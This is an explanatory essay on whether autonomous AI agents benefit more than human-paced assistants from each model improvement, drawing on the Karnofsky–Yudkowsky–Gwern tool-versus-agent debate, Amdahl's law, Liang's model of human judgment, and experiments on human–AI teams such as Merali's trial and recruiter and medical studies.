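# Do autonomous AI agents gain more from each improvement in AI models than assistants that work at human pace?

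## The argument and its premises

An AI assistant produces output that a person reads and acts on before it has any effect, such as a draft letter or a suggested line of code. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal without a person deciding each one. Companies often build both on the same AI model, usually a large language model. Developers train a large language model on great quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, then adapt it to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Improving the shared model therefore improves both the assistant and the agent.

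Many people who write about AI expect autonomous agents to gain more from each model improvement than assistants do. Somebody has to read, judge and decide on whatever an assistant produces, and people do this at much the same speed whichever model they use, while agents can run faster and in greater numbers. If they are right, ordinary progress in the underlying models would favour autonomy over assistance even if nobody set out to build better agents, which is a problem for anyone who would prefer the opposite.

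### One task, done both ways

To book a family trip with an assistant, a person describes the trip, gets a shortlist of trains and hotels, compares them, asks for changes and makes the bookings. With an agent, the person describes the trip and sets a budget, and the agent searches, compares options, pays and sends a confirmation for the person to look over. Both products can run on the same model, which is then called a shared model. A general capability gain is an improvement in that model that raises performance across many tasks, regardless of the product.

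The two products can be compared by value captured, which is the worth of the finished work minus the cost of human time, computing and errors. Suppose a booked trip is worth $40 to the family (roughly what they would pay someone to arrange it) and the person's time costs 50 cents a minute. The assistant takes 24 minutes of that time, or $12, and small slips cost $1 on average, so it leaves $27. The agent takes only four minutes, or $2, plus $1 of computing, but one booking in four goes wrong at a cost of $60, which averages $15 per booking. That leaves $22, so the family is better off staying with the assistant.

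With a better model, the assistant's shortlists improve, the person needs 20 minutes, and slips halve, so the assistant's net value rises by $2.50 to $29.50. The agent now gets one booking in twenty wrong, which costs $3 per booking on average, and its net value rises by $12 to $34.

These prices are invented, and some other prices would reverse the result. The agent's entire $12 gain came from fewer errors, since it ran no faster and the person spent four minutes on it both before and after the improvement. An already reliable agent would have had little to gain on this task.

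Many products fall between autonomous agents and assistants. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is close to an assistant, but an assistant is effectively an agent if its user approves everything without reading it.

### From Google Maps to removing the human

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the distinction in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) kept returning to the example of Google Maps, which recommends a route and lets the driver change the settings but does not drive the car. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to work the same way. He also expected that in any given field, a team of people and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone.

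A year later, Karnofsky (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that a "tool" and an agent differ in only one step. Both use the data to calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure, but the tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Practically all existing software allowed this, so Karnofsky thought the tool was the natural default for AI too.

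Karnofsky preferred tools for safety reasons and more or less took their usefulness for granted. He accepted that when a tool proposes to collect more data, people might drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work. Tallinn had already argued to him in 2011 that rival groups with such systems would be under pressure to cut the time each system spends waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner of so powerful a system would probably win outright. In 2012 he added that anyone who released an agent to win a race would be defying ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against such people. Both answers concern a race for power and don't address ordinary firms that want to save on staff time.

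That version is clearer in the institute's answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012), which pointed out that most software runs without asking for human input. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that designers leave people out because getting human advice is usually too burdensome or adds too little. They mostly include people where software cannot yet do something that people can, as when a person suggests a route to a proof and a theorem-proving program follows it.

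Yudkowsky weighed advantages and disadvantages at a single moment, while the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, asked how the balance changes over time. He started from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster the whole process can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, a better algorithm can at most double the system's speed. This led to his central claim: "As the AI gets better, the gain from replacing the human increases greatly".

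Suppose an AI needs ten minutes for a job and a person needs another ten to check it. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes eleven minutes with the person and one minute without, so removing the person makes it eleven times faster. The saving is ten minutes per job in both cases, but the faster system could finish more jobs in a day. That extra capacity is valuable only if there are enough additional jobs worth doing, as there are in high-frequency trading but not in booking a family's holidays.

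Gwern gave other economic reasons. He argued that a person in the loop can introduce more errors than they correct, which he thought had happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. He also argued that people want results more than advice. He granted that regulation, unusual cases and the fear of rare disasters might slow agents down, and he expected users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which in 2016 they were for nearly all office work.

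Others have since applied the same reasoning to people who work with AI in a restricted, specialised role. "Cyborgism" is the idea that researchers should closely steer a language model instead of handing it the whole job. In a forum discussion of the idea, one commenter argued that agents would do better than such pairings because of Amdahl's law.

Gwern considered another argument in the essay more important. He held that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute on a hard case. He also argued that an agent that only answers questions is a tool, so an agent with enough data to learn when not to act should always do at least as well as a tool. If he is right, the best models would be those that developers train by letting them act. Assistants could still benefit, since developers can use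 such a model in an assistant as easily as in an agent.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed the link between intelligence and agency. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no goals of its own. Barak sees a language model as a similar tool for intelligence, a generic problem-solver that can serve a human or an AI agent equally. He estimated that training the underlying text predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing behind a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, and adapting it into an agent would account for the rest. When readers brought up Gwern's essay, he replied that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He argued that training on fixed data is the efficient way to produce intelligence, and that agents are one use for it.

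Barak did not claim that the world could get the same economic benefits from tools alone, or that people must always stay in the loop. One commenter objected that developers can very easily turn a text predictor into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do it. Barak had never denied that this is easy, and his reply does not refute the claim about competition. His argument is about where capability comes from, and Gwern's economic argument is about who earns more from it, so both can be right. Together they describe the booking example, in which two products use the same model but gain unequally.

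The 99.9% figure is from 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) over long tasks. Improvements from such training may help agents first. To that extent, they are not general capability gains, and agents would pull ahead for a reason unrelated to human reading speed.

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason why experts seemed unworried about AI, and that he changed his view of the risks as he got to know the researchers.

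### Three premises and a conclusion

Without its history, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human time per task, meaning the minutes a person spends instructing, reading, judging, correcting and deciding, does not fall much as models improve.
2. This time limits what assistance can yield.
3. Agents face no such limit.
4. So agents gain more than assistants from each improvement in the models.

Whether human time per task stays constant as models improve has to be measured. A better model might reduce it by giving shorter answers that need less correcting, or increase it by giving longer answers on harder subjects. Time could also fall because users check less. Gwern noted that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. That would not support the case for assistants, because a user who has stopped checking is no longer using an assistant in the sense defined above.

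The time people need to make decisions limits how many they can make with an assistant's help, but it may not limit how valuable each decision is. A doctor who needs ten minutes to settle a diagnosis can settle only six an hour, however good the software. But a better model may make each diagnosis more likely to be right, which makes the hour more valuable. Assistance therefore reaches a ceiling only if the value of each decision also levels off. This clearly happens in some work, such as booking trains, where the room for improvement is limited. It is much less obvious in medicine or research.

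The contrast with agents is overstated. Somebody still has to tell an agent what to do and check whether it was done, and the four minutes in the booking example did not shrink when the model improved. Liang (2026) built a formal model of human judgment as an irreducible serial step and applied it to people who work with agents. In the model, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as any of it needs fresh human judgment. If checking an agent's work took as long as reading an assistant's answer, most of the agent's advantage in human time would disappear.

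Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong because of the word "each". A ceiling on assistance guarantees that agents will gain more once assistance is close to the ceiling, but not that they will gain more from the next improvement. An earlier version of the booking agent that got every second booking wrong would leave the family $7 per trip, against $27 for the assistant. Improving it until it failed one time in three would raise that to $17, but the family would gain nothing from this because they would still use the assistant. Over that stretch, the whole benefit of better models comes through the assistant. The argument therefore needs another premise, that agents are already good enough for people to choose them, and whether this is true will differ from one kind of work to the next.

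### What "gain more" can mean

The phrase "gain more" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It can mean a larger absolute gain, a larger proportional gain or a rising share of the total, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. If an improvement raises the yearly value of assistance from 100 to 120 and that of autonomy from 10 to 25, in arbitrary units, assistance has the larger absolute gain, but autonomy has the larger proportional gain and a rising share of the total.

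| | Assistance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 100 | 10 |
| Value after | 120 | 25 |
| Absolute gain | 20 | 15 |
| Proportional gain | 20% | 150% |
| Share of the total before | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the total after | 83% | 17% |

Assistance gained more in absolute terms, but autonomy gained more in proportion, and its share nearly doubled. This table could therefore support either the claim that agents benefit most from better models or the claim that assistants do.

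If autonomy and assistance are the only two categories, autonomy gains share exactly when it grows by the larger percentage, because its share depends only on the ratio of autonomy to assistance. This need not hold if the total includes a third category, such as work that people do without AI. Autonomy could then outgrow assistance and still lose share, if the unaided work grew faster than either.

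The fact that autonomy's share is rising is little guide to how large it will eventually be. If both percentage gains in the table repeat with the next improvement, assistance goes from 120 to 144 and autonomy from 25 to 62.5, so autonomy also has the larger absolute gain. After two more improvements, autonomy is nearly twice the size of assistance. If the absolute gains repeat instead, 20 for assistance and 15 for autonomy each time, autonomy's share still rises at every step, to 22% after the second improvement, but it approaches 43% without reaching it. The first two rows of the table fit both cases, and large percentage gains are easy to get from a small base.

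Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A firm that sells assistants, or a worker who uses one, has reason to look at the absolute gain on their own side, where 20 is a good year. An investor choosing between the two kinds of company will care about proportional gains. Someone who worries about decisions passing out of human hands might watch the agents' share, but many of the dangers don't depend on it. If the harm comes from what agents do unsupervised, it rises with the agents' figure of 25, whether assistance stands at 120 or 1,200.

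## How human time limits the speed gain from a better assistant

The limit in the second premise comes from Amdahl's law, which Gwern borrowed from computing. For assisted work, the law implies that a task can't take less time than a person spends on it.

Let h be human time as a share of the time the whole task takes. The rest of the work takes the remaining share, 1 − h. If a better model makes the rest s times faster, the task takes h + (1 − h)/s of its original time. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

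speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. If the person's part took a quarter of the original time (h = 1/4) and doesn't get shorter, the whole task can run at most four times as fast.

### A 60-minute task

Suppose a consultant needs an hour to write a client memo. She spends 15 minutes deciding what it should argue and whether the draft makes the case. She spends the other 45 minutes finding figures, drafting and formatting, all of which an assistant can speed up.

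| Speed of the other work | Her judgment (min) | Other work (min) | Total (min) | Overall speed-up | Her share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 45 | 60 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 times faster | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 4 times faster | 15 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 8 times faster | 15 | 5.6 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 73% |
| Instant | 15 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 100% |

The first doubling of the assistant's speed saves 22.5 minutes, but the third saves less than six. A fourth would save 2.8 minutes, slightly less than the consultant would save by cutting her own 15 minutes to 12.

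The limit is very sensitive to the person's share when that share is small. Liang, whose model of human judgment appears in the previous section, applies the law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and that the other 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another. Science could then go at most ten times faster, so a century of progress would take at least ten years, which is the slow end of the forecast. The fast end requires the insights to take up no more than 5% of the work, and a guess isn't precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

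Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size. Liang mentions the standard reply, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988, that people with faster machines often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The consultant could keep spending an hour on each memo and have the assistant do eight times as much research in the 45 minutes. She would then get through work that used to take 375 minutes, a 6.25-fold gain, and the gain has no upper limit as the assistant speeds up. But she only gets this gain if she can still judge a memo based on eight times as much research in 15 minutes.

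### How fast people read and how fast models write

People normally read a text before they judge it, and reading speed can barely improve. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300.

Reading is slow partly because the eye moves across a line in jumps and takes in text only when it stops. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation in which a reader takes in seven letters per stop and makes four stops per second, which comes to about 280 words per minute. He also cites a review by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without severe loss of understanding. Spoken answers wouldn't help, because people read at about the same speed as they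 listen most efficiently, according to a later study, *A Lingering Question Addressed*.

AI models write much faster than people read. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. In November 2026 the ten highest-scoring entries on the *LLM Leaderboard* of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis took 3.6 to 9 seconds to write a 500-token answer, counting from the first token. That is 56 to 139 tokens per second, or about 2,500 to 6,300 words per minute, which is 11 to 26 times the speed of an average reader. In 15 minutes the consultant could read about 3,600 words, which the slowest of these models would write in under a minute and a half.

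However, current models often take a long time to start answering because they first work through the problem in text that the user usually doesn't see. Users can often choose how much of this reasoning a model does. The table below gives figures from Artificial Analysis for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at each reasoning setting, based on a 500-token answer. That is about 375 words, which an average reader needs 95 seconds to read.

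| Reasoning setting | Score on the firm's intelligence index | Wait before the answer (s) | Writing the answer (s) | Reading the answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 11 | 6 | 95 |
| Medium | 48 | 23 | 6 | 95 |
| High | 52 | 47 | 6 | 95 |
| Extra high | 57 | 146 | 6 | 95 |
| Maximum | 59 | 627 | 5 | 95 |

At the three lower settings, the reader takes longer than the model. At the maximum setting, the model takes more than ten minutes, and most of that time goes toward two extra points on the index. A better answer can therefore make an assisted task slower. This long wait may not be permanent, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 58 at its medium setting after a wait of 18 seconds. The waits are also hard to measure consistently. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting, the leaderboard lists 348 seconds, while Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*,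 lists 208.

Developers are reducing the time models take to complete a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the index score of its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but took an average of 1.3 minutes per benchmark task instead of 2.7. If a person had to add 15 minutes of judgment to such a task, roughly halving the model's time would shorten the total by about 8%, from 17.7 minutes to 16.3.

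### Liang's "novelty bottleneck"

The consultant's bigger memo depended on her judgment taking no longer as the task grew. Liang argues that it would take longer. He treats a task as a series of E small decisions, of which a share ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The human effort in his model also goes into assisted work, and it has four parts:

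- Specifying what the system cannot infer for itself. This takes effort in proportion to the number of novel decisions, ν × E.
- Verifying the output. A bigger task produces more output, so inspecting even a fixed fraction of it takes more effort.
- Correcting mistakes. Small errors add up and the work drifts away from what the person intended, so the person has to step in at regular intervals. A task twice as long needs twice as many of these interventions.
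- Dividing the work into pieces that the system can handle. Liang gives no separate argument for why this grows with the task.

He writes c with a subscript for the cost of each of the last three parts per decision, and adds up the four:

human effort = (ν + c_verify + c_correct + c_divide) × E

A more capable system lowers the four numbers in the brackets, but a task twice as big still takes twice the human effort unless all four reach zero. If they do, human effort drops to a constant, such as the time it takes to make one request. According to Liang, there is no intermediate stage where effort grows more slowly than the task.

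Liang then simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. He assumed that specifying a novel decision took 1 unit of human effort, checking any decision took 0.05 and fixing an error took 2. In the "medium novelty" case, 30% of decisions were novel, and the system got 95% of the routine decisions and 30% of the novel ones right. Human effort averaged 0.84 units per decision. With the same share of novel decisions, a more capable system got 99% of the routine decisions and 70% of the novel ones right. It also caught 80% of its own errors, and checking took 0.02 units per decision. Human effort fell to 0.36 units per decision.

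Liang reports only the totals, but his inputs are enough to work out the parts.

| Human effort per decision | Less capable system | More capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Verifying | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correcting | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer corrections. Specifying took as much effort as before, so its share of the total rose from 36% with the less capable system to 83% with the more capable one. Amdahl's law therefore also applies within the person's own time. Even a perfect system that needed no checking would require 0.30 units of effort per decision, so further progress could reduce the effort by a factor of at most 1.2 unless fewer decisions were novel.

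When 80% of decisions were novel, the less capable system required 1.99 units of effort. Liang sets the effort of working without AI at 1, so the person would be better off doing the job alone.

The inputs are invented, and the simulation cannot test whether real work behaves this way. It adds the same expected cost for every decision, so the total was bound to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. It also leaves out the work of dividing up the task. Liang says plainly that the simulation doesn't prove the model, and that the proportional growth is largely built into its assumptions, of which there are five:

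1. Decisions are independent of one another, and each adds a similar amount to what the person has to specify.
2. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the share of novel ones is constant.
3. Somebody has to inspect the output in order to verify it.
4. The person knows what they want before the work starts.
5. The system does not learn during the task.

The proportional growth comes mainly from assumptions 1 and 2. Assumption 1 fails if one instruction can settle hundreds of later decisions, as a publisher's style guide does for a whole book. A bigger task may then need hardly any more specifying. Liang accepts that such instructions could cut the effort of specifying by a large factor, but he expects that effort to keep growing almost as fast as the task.

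Liang expects assumption 5 to fail first. If a system learned so quickly that the share of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, the amount of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. A task of 100 decisions would then take about 5.2 units of specifying, and one of 1,000 about 7.5. Liang knows of no current system that learns this quickly. Today's models keep the text of the current task available but don't update what they learned in training.

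That text already provides some of the benefits of learning, though. A user who asks for British spelling on page one doesn't usually need to ask again on page two. When the same few preferences keep coming up in a task, the share of novel decisions should therefore fall as the work goes on, even if the model doesn't change. Liang says his prediction that there will be no stage in between is the one most likely to be wrong.

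Even if all five assumptions hold, Liang's result is only weak evidence about the first premise. He claims that human effort grows with the size of the task, whereas the premise is that human time for a given task does not fall much as models improve. In his simulation, that time fell by more than half. He also expects the share of novel decisions to shrink over the years as systems absorb more experience. His model is therefore evidence against the premise as stated, but it supports a weaker version, that some human time remains as long as any decision is novel.

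### Which parts of human time can shrink

Time spent on corrections can fall the most, because a model that makes no mistakes needs no corrections. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that measures, among other things, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. This rate fell from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 51% for Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly. Such wrong answers take up a lot of a user's time because they often look just like right ones, and at a rate of 51% there are still many to correct.

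People can also spend less time giving instructions, because a better model infers more of what they mean. In a separate simulation, Liang varied only how much of the person's intent the system could infer. Human effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when the system inferred nothing to 0.15 when it inferred 90%. A system that remembers the user's earlier work would need even less instruction.

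Reading time falls if answers get shorter, but good evidence that they do is hard to find. In the same September test, Astra matched the index score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output, 27,000 tokens per task against 78,000. But output tokens include the model's reasoning, most of which the user never reads. An average reader would need almost an hour and a half to read 27,000 tokens. Astra's final answers could therefore have been longer than Claude Fable 5.1's even though its total output was smaller.

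Better models don't always present their work better either. On the firm's test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its presentation was worse. A reader may then need more time to understand the analysis.

Working out what one wants is harder to speed up. Liang imagines somebody with $10,000 who asks an AI system for an app that earns $100,000 a year. Even this specific goal leaves open whether the person would accept an app that is only just legal, or one that collapses after six months. Many people find out what they want only when they see a proposal they dislike. This is why assumption 4 often fails in creative work, and here its failure strengthens Liang's case, because the person has to keep reacting as the work goes on. A better model might show the person an unwelcome option earlier, but the person still has to react to it.

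Taking responsibility also takes human time. Whoever signs a prescription or a tax return is responsible for its contents, even if software wrote every line. A good assistant can help the person check it faster, for example by linking each figure to its source document, and a long record of correct work may justify a quicker check. The check still takes some time, because signing means that the person has looked at the document. People can also hand over responsibility, as they do when they hire an accountant, but software that takes it over completely is no longer an assistant.

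A better model can raise the limit on the consultant's speed-up by shortening her own part of the work. Suppose her 15 minutes consist of three for instructing, four for reading, three for correcting and five for deciding what she is willing to put her name to. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example. If a better model cuts instructing to two minutes, reading to two and correcting to one, while deciding still takes five, her part takes 10 minutes and the limit on the overall speed-up rises from 4 times to 6 times. With the other work eight times faster, the memo takes 15.6 minutes instead of 20.6. If only the deciding remained, the limit would be 12 times.

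Researchers have timed people working with successive AI models and found that assisted tasks get faster from year to year. The time saved can come from the model's part of the work, the person's part, or both.

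## Whether a better model improves the work of the person it assists

The value of an hour of assisted work is the number of decisions a person makes in that hour multiplied by the value of each decision. Human time limits only the number of decisions. If better advice doubled the value of each of the consultant's memos, her hour would be worth twice as much even if she finished no more of them.

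A better model improves a person's work only if they recognise the better advice and use it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI system's. If they weigh the two correctly, they are at least as accurate as the better source, and more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains theirs. Their work would therefore approach perfection as the AI did, so any limit on the quality of assisted work has to come from how people actually treat advice. In the same model, people who weigh the AI's evidence badly can be less accurate than the AI alone, or even less accurate than they would be without it.

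### When it pays to override the model

Suppose a person makes yes-or-no decisions and has the last word on each of the model's recommendations. Overriding a wrong recommendation makes the decision right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Let m be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that the person overrides, and b the share of wrong ones that they override. Then:

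assisted accuracy = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

The table shows what happens if the person overrides 10% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones.

| Model alone | Person with the model | Difference the person makes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| 85% | 84% | −1 point |
| 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| 99% | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

When the model's accuracy rises by ten points, the accuracy of the person it assists rises by only four. The person's accuracy can't exceed 90%, because they reject a tenth of the model's correct recommendations. Once the model is right more than about 83% of the time, it is more accurate alone than the person is with its help. An assistant can therefore keep gaining from better models and still fall behind a system that acts on its own recommendations.

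To improve on the model, the person has to be more than m/(1 − m) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, where m is the model's accuracy. That ratio is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. As the model improves, a person whose judgment stays the same will eventually fall short of it.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the person's habits don't change. Someone who noticed that the model had improved could override it less often and so keep up with it. They could also stop paying attention and miss mistakes that they used to catch. Experiments are needed to find out which of these people do.

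### A trial with 13 models

Merali (2025) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task typical of their profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing the results of a marketing test. He randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 language models, which they used through a chat website, or to a control group without AI. He preregistered the trial, filing its design before running it. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience and pass a screening that turned away about 90% of applicants.

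The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Professionals with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results on a scale from 0 to 7. Each participant earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it got a grade of 5 or higher.

AI of any kind raised the average grade across all tasks from 3.32 to 3.91, after adjusting for profession and task. To find out whether better models helped more, Merali compared the participants' grades with the computing power used to train each model, a rough measure of its capability. He restricted this comparison to analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside software. A model could complete these tasks on its own, so he also had graders mark answers that 11 of the models produced without human help.

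| Analysis and writing tasks | Average grade with weaker models | Average grade with the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Person with the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Person without AI | 3.52 | 3.52 |

The grade of the models' own work rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, while assisted work stayed near 4.35 whichever model people used. People improved the drafts of weak models but made the work of strong models worse.

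The estimated slope for assisted work was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute (p ≈ 0.85), with a margin of error from about −0.33 to +0.27. The trial may therefore have been too small to detect a slight benefit from better models, but assisted grades very probably rose more slowly than the models' own grades.

Merali argues that people settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the model. The bonus may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 paid no more than a grade of 5. But the bonus can't explain why people with the strongest models scored below 5. Many of them would have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Either they couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own version, or they never got one that was better because they asked for help with only parts of the task. These two explanations have different remedies,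 and the trial doesn't show which is right.

The trial's best-known result is that each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. This is less secure than the result on quality. Merali plotted time against each model's release date, in months since November 2022, and put the control group at month zero. The slope therefore mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of having any model. The same method gives an apparent rise in grades of 0.38 points a year on the analysis and writing tasks, although grades did not rise with compute among people who had AI.

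Among people with AI in Merali's study, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time on tasks, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). Even compared with the control group, which had no AI and took almost 27 minutes, people with AI were only 101 seconds faster on average, and chance could explain that difference too.

If the 8% figure is right and quality stays flat, a person can complete almost 9% more tasks per hour each year. Human time eventually limits this kind of gain.

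The tasks lasted 20 to 60 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence about projects that take days. Participants had only a text chat with very limited access to tools. This probably mattered most for tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised grades on those tasks by only 0.27 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.82 points on analysis and writing. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap would now be wider if people still turned in work that scored 4.3 points. However, an assistant that delivers a finished document might make it easier for people to leave good work alone.

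### Who does better alone

Merali's participants lost quality when the model was better than they were, as did people in many earlier experiments with other kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

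| Human–AI team compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task, as the bird classifiers were, are also good at judging when to trust the AI and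 when to override it.

As models improve, more tasks will come to resemble the hotel reviews, but the assisted person can still benefit. In experiments where the AI was stronger than the person, teams beat unaided people by 0.74, more than the overall average, but like the person in the invented table, they still did worse than the AI alone.

These comparisons are between different experiments, so the tasks and participants varied along with the quality of the AI. The results also differed enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. About 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. On the few tasks that involved creating something, the team beat both of its members by 0.19 on average. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the losses on decision tasks probably wasn't.

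*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a more recent meta-analysis that software updates as new studies appear, largely agrees. It too finds that the strongest predictor of how much AI helps is whether the person or the AI does better alone. Teams beat unaided people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. It also reports that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether this helps. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from having both do the whole task and letting the weaker one make the final decision.

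### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Few experiments vary the quality of the AI while keeping everything else the same. Dell'Acqua did this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters got no AI, while others got recommendations that were right in about 75%, 85% or practically all cases. He told those with AI roughly how accurate it was and let them practise with it first.

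| Recommendations | AI alone | Recruiters with the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 s |
| Right in about 75% of cases | 75% | 75.4% | 30 s |
| Right in about 85% of cases | 85% | 74.4% | 19 s |
| Practically always right | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 s |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI did worse than those with the 75% AI because they paid less attention. The evidence for a real difference in accuracy is weak. When decisions were scored as right or wrong, the one-point gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference would replicate. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the percentage, so it's unclear which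 of these differences the recruiters were reacting to.

Collins instead concludes from the same numbers that the recruiters interfered too much. With the AI that was 85% accurate, the right recommendations they turned into mistakes outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected by about 11 per hundred. Recruiters whose AI was practically always right still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them how accurate it was.

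Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% did not measurably improve the recruiters' decisions, but it cut the time they spent on each application by 11 seconds, or more than a third. Raising the AI's accuracy further, to near perfection, increased the recruiters' accuracy by about ten points.

Dell'Acqua also has a theory of why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In his mathematical model, a person can either rely on the AI or make an effort to find the right answer. They make the effort only when the AI's signal leaves them unsure enough to justify it. Every decision is right if the AI is useless, because the person always checks, and also if it is perfect, even though the person never checks. In between, they sometimes rely on a wrong signal.

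The conclusion depends on the assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. The recruiters without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. When people's own judgment is that unreliable, paying more attention can't raise accuracy to the level of a good AI, and may lower it. Dell'Acqua recognises that the assumption is unrealistic and says he made it to keep the mathematics simple. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) develops a related theory in which people adjust their effort to what they believe a larger model can do, so mistaken beliefs affect the joint result.

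### Doctors

Medicine is a good test because doctors know the subject and better decisions matter a lot. The most striking case in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such research, is a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested only one model, so it doesn't show how a better one would have affected the doctors' scores. But a doctor who gains two points from a model that scores 92% is unlikely to gain much from one that scores 95%, unless something else changes.

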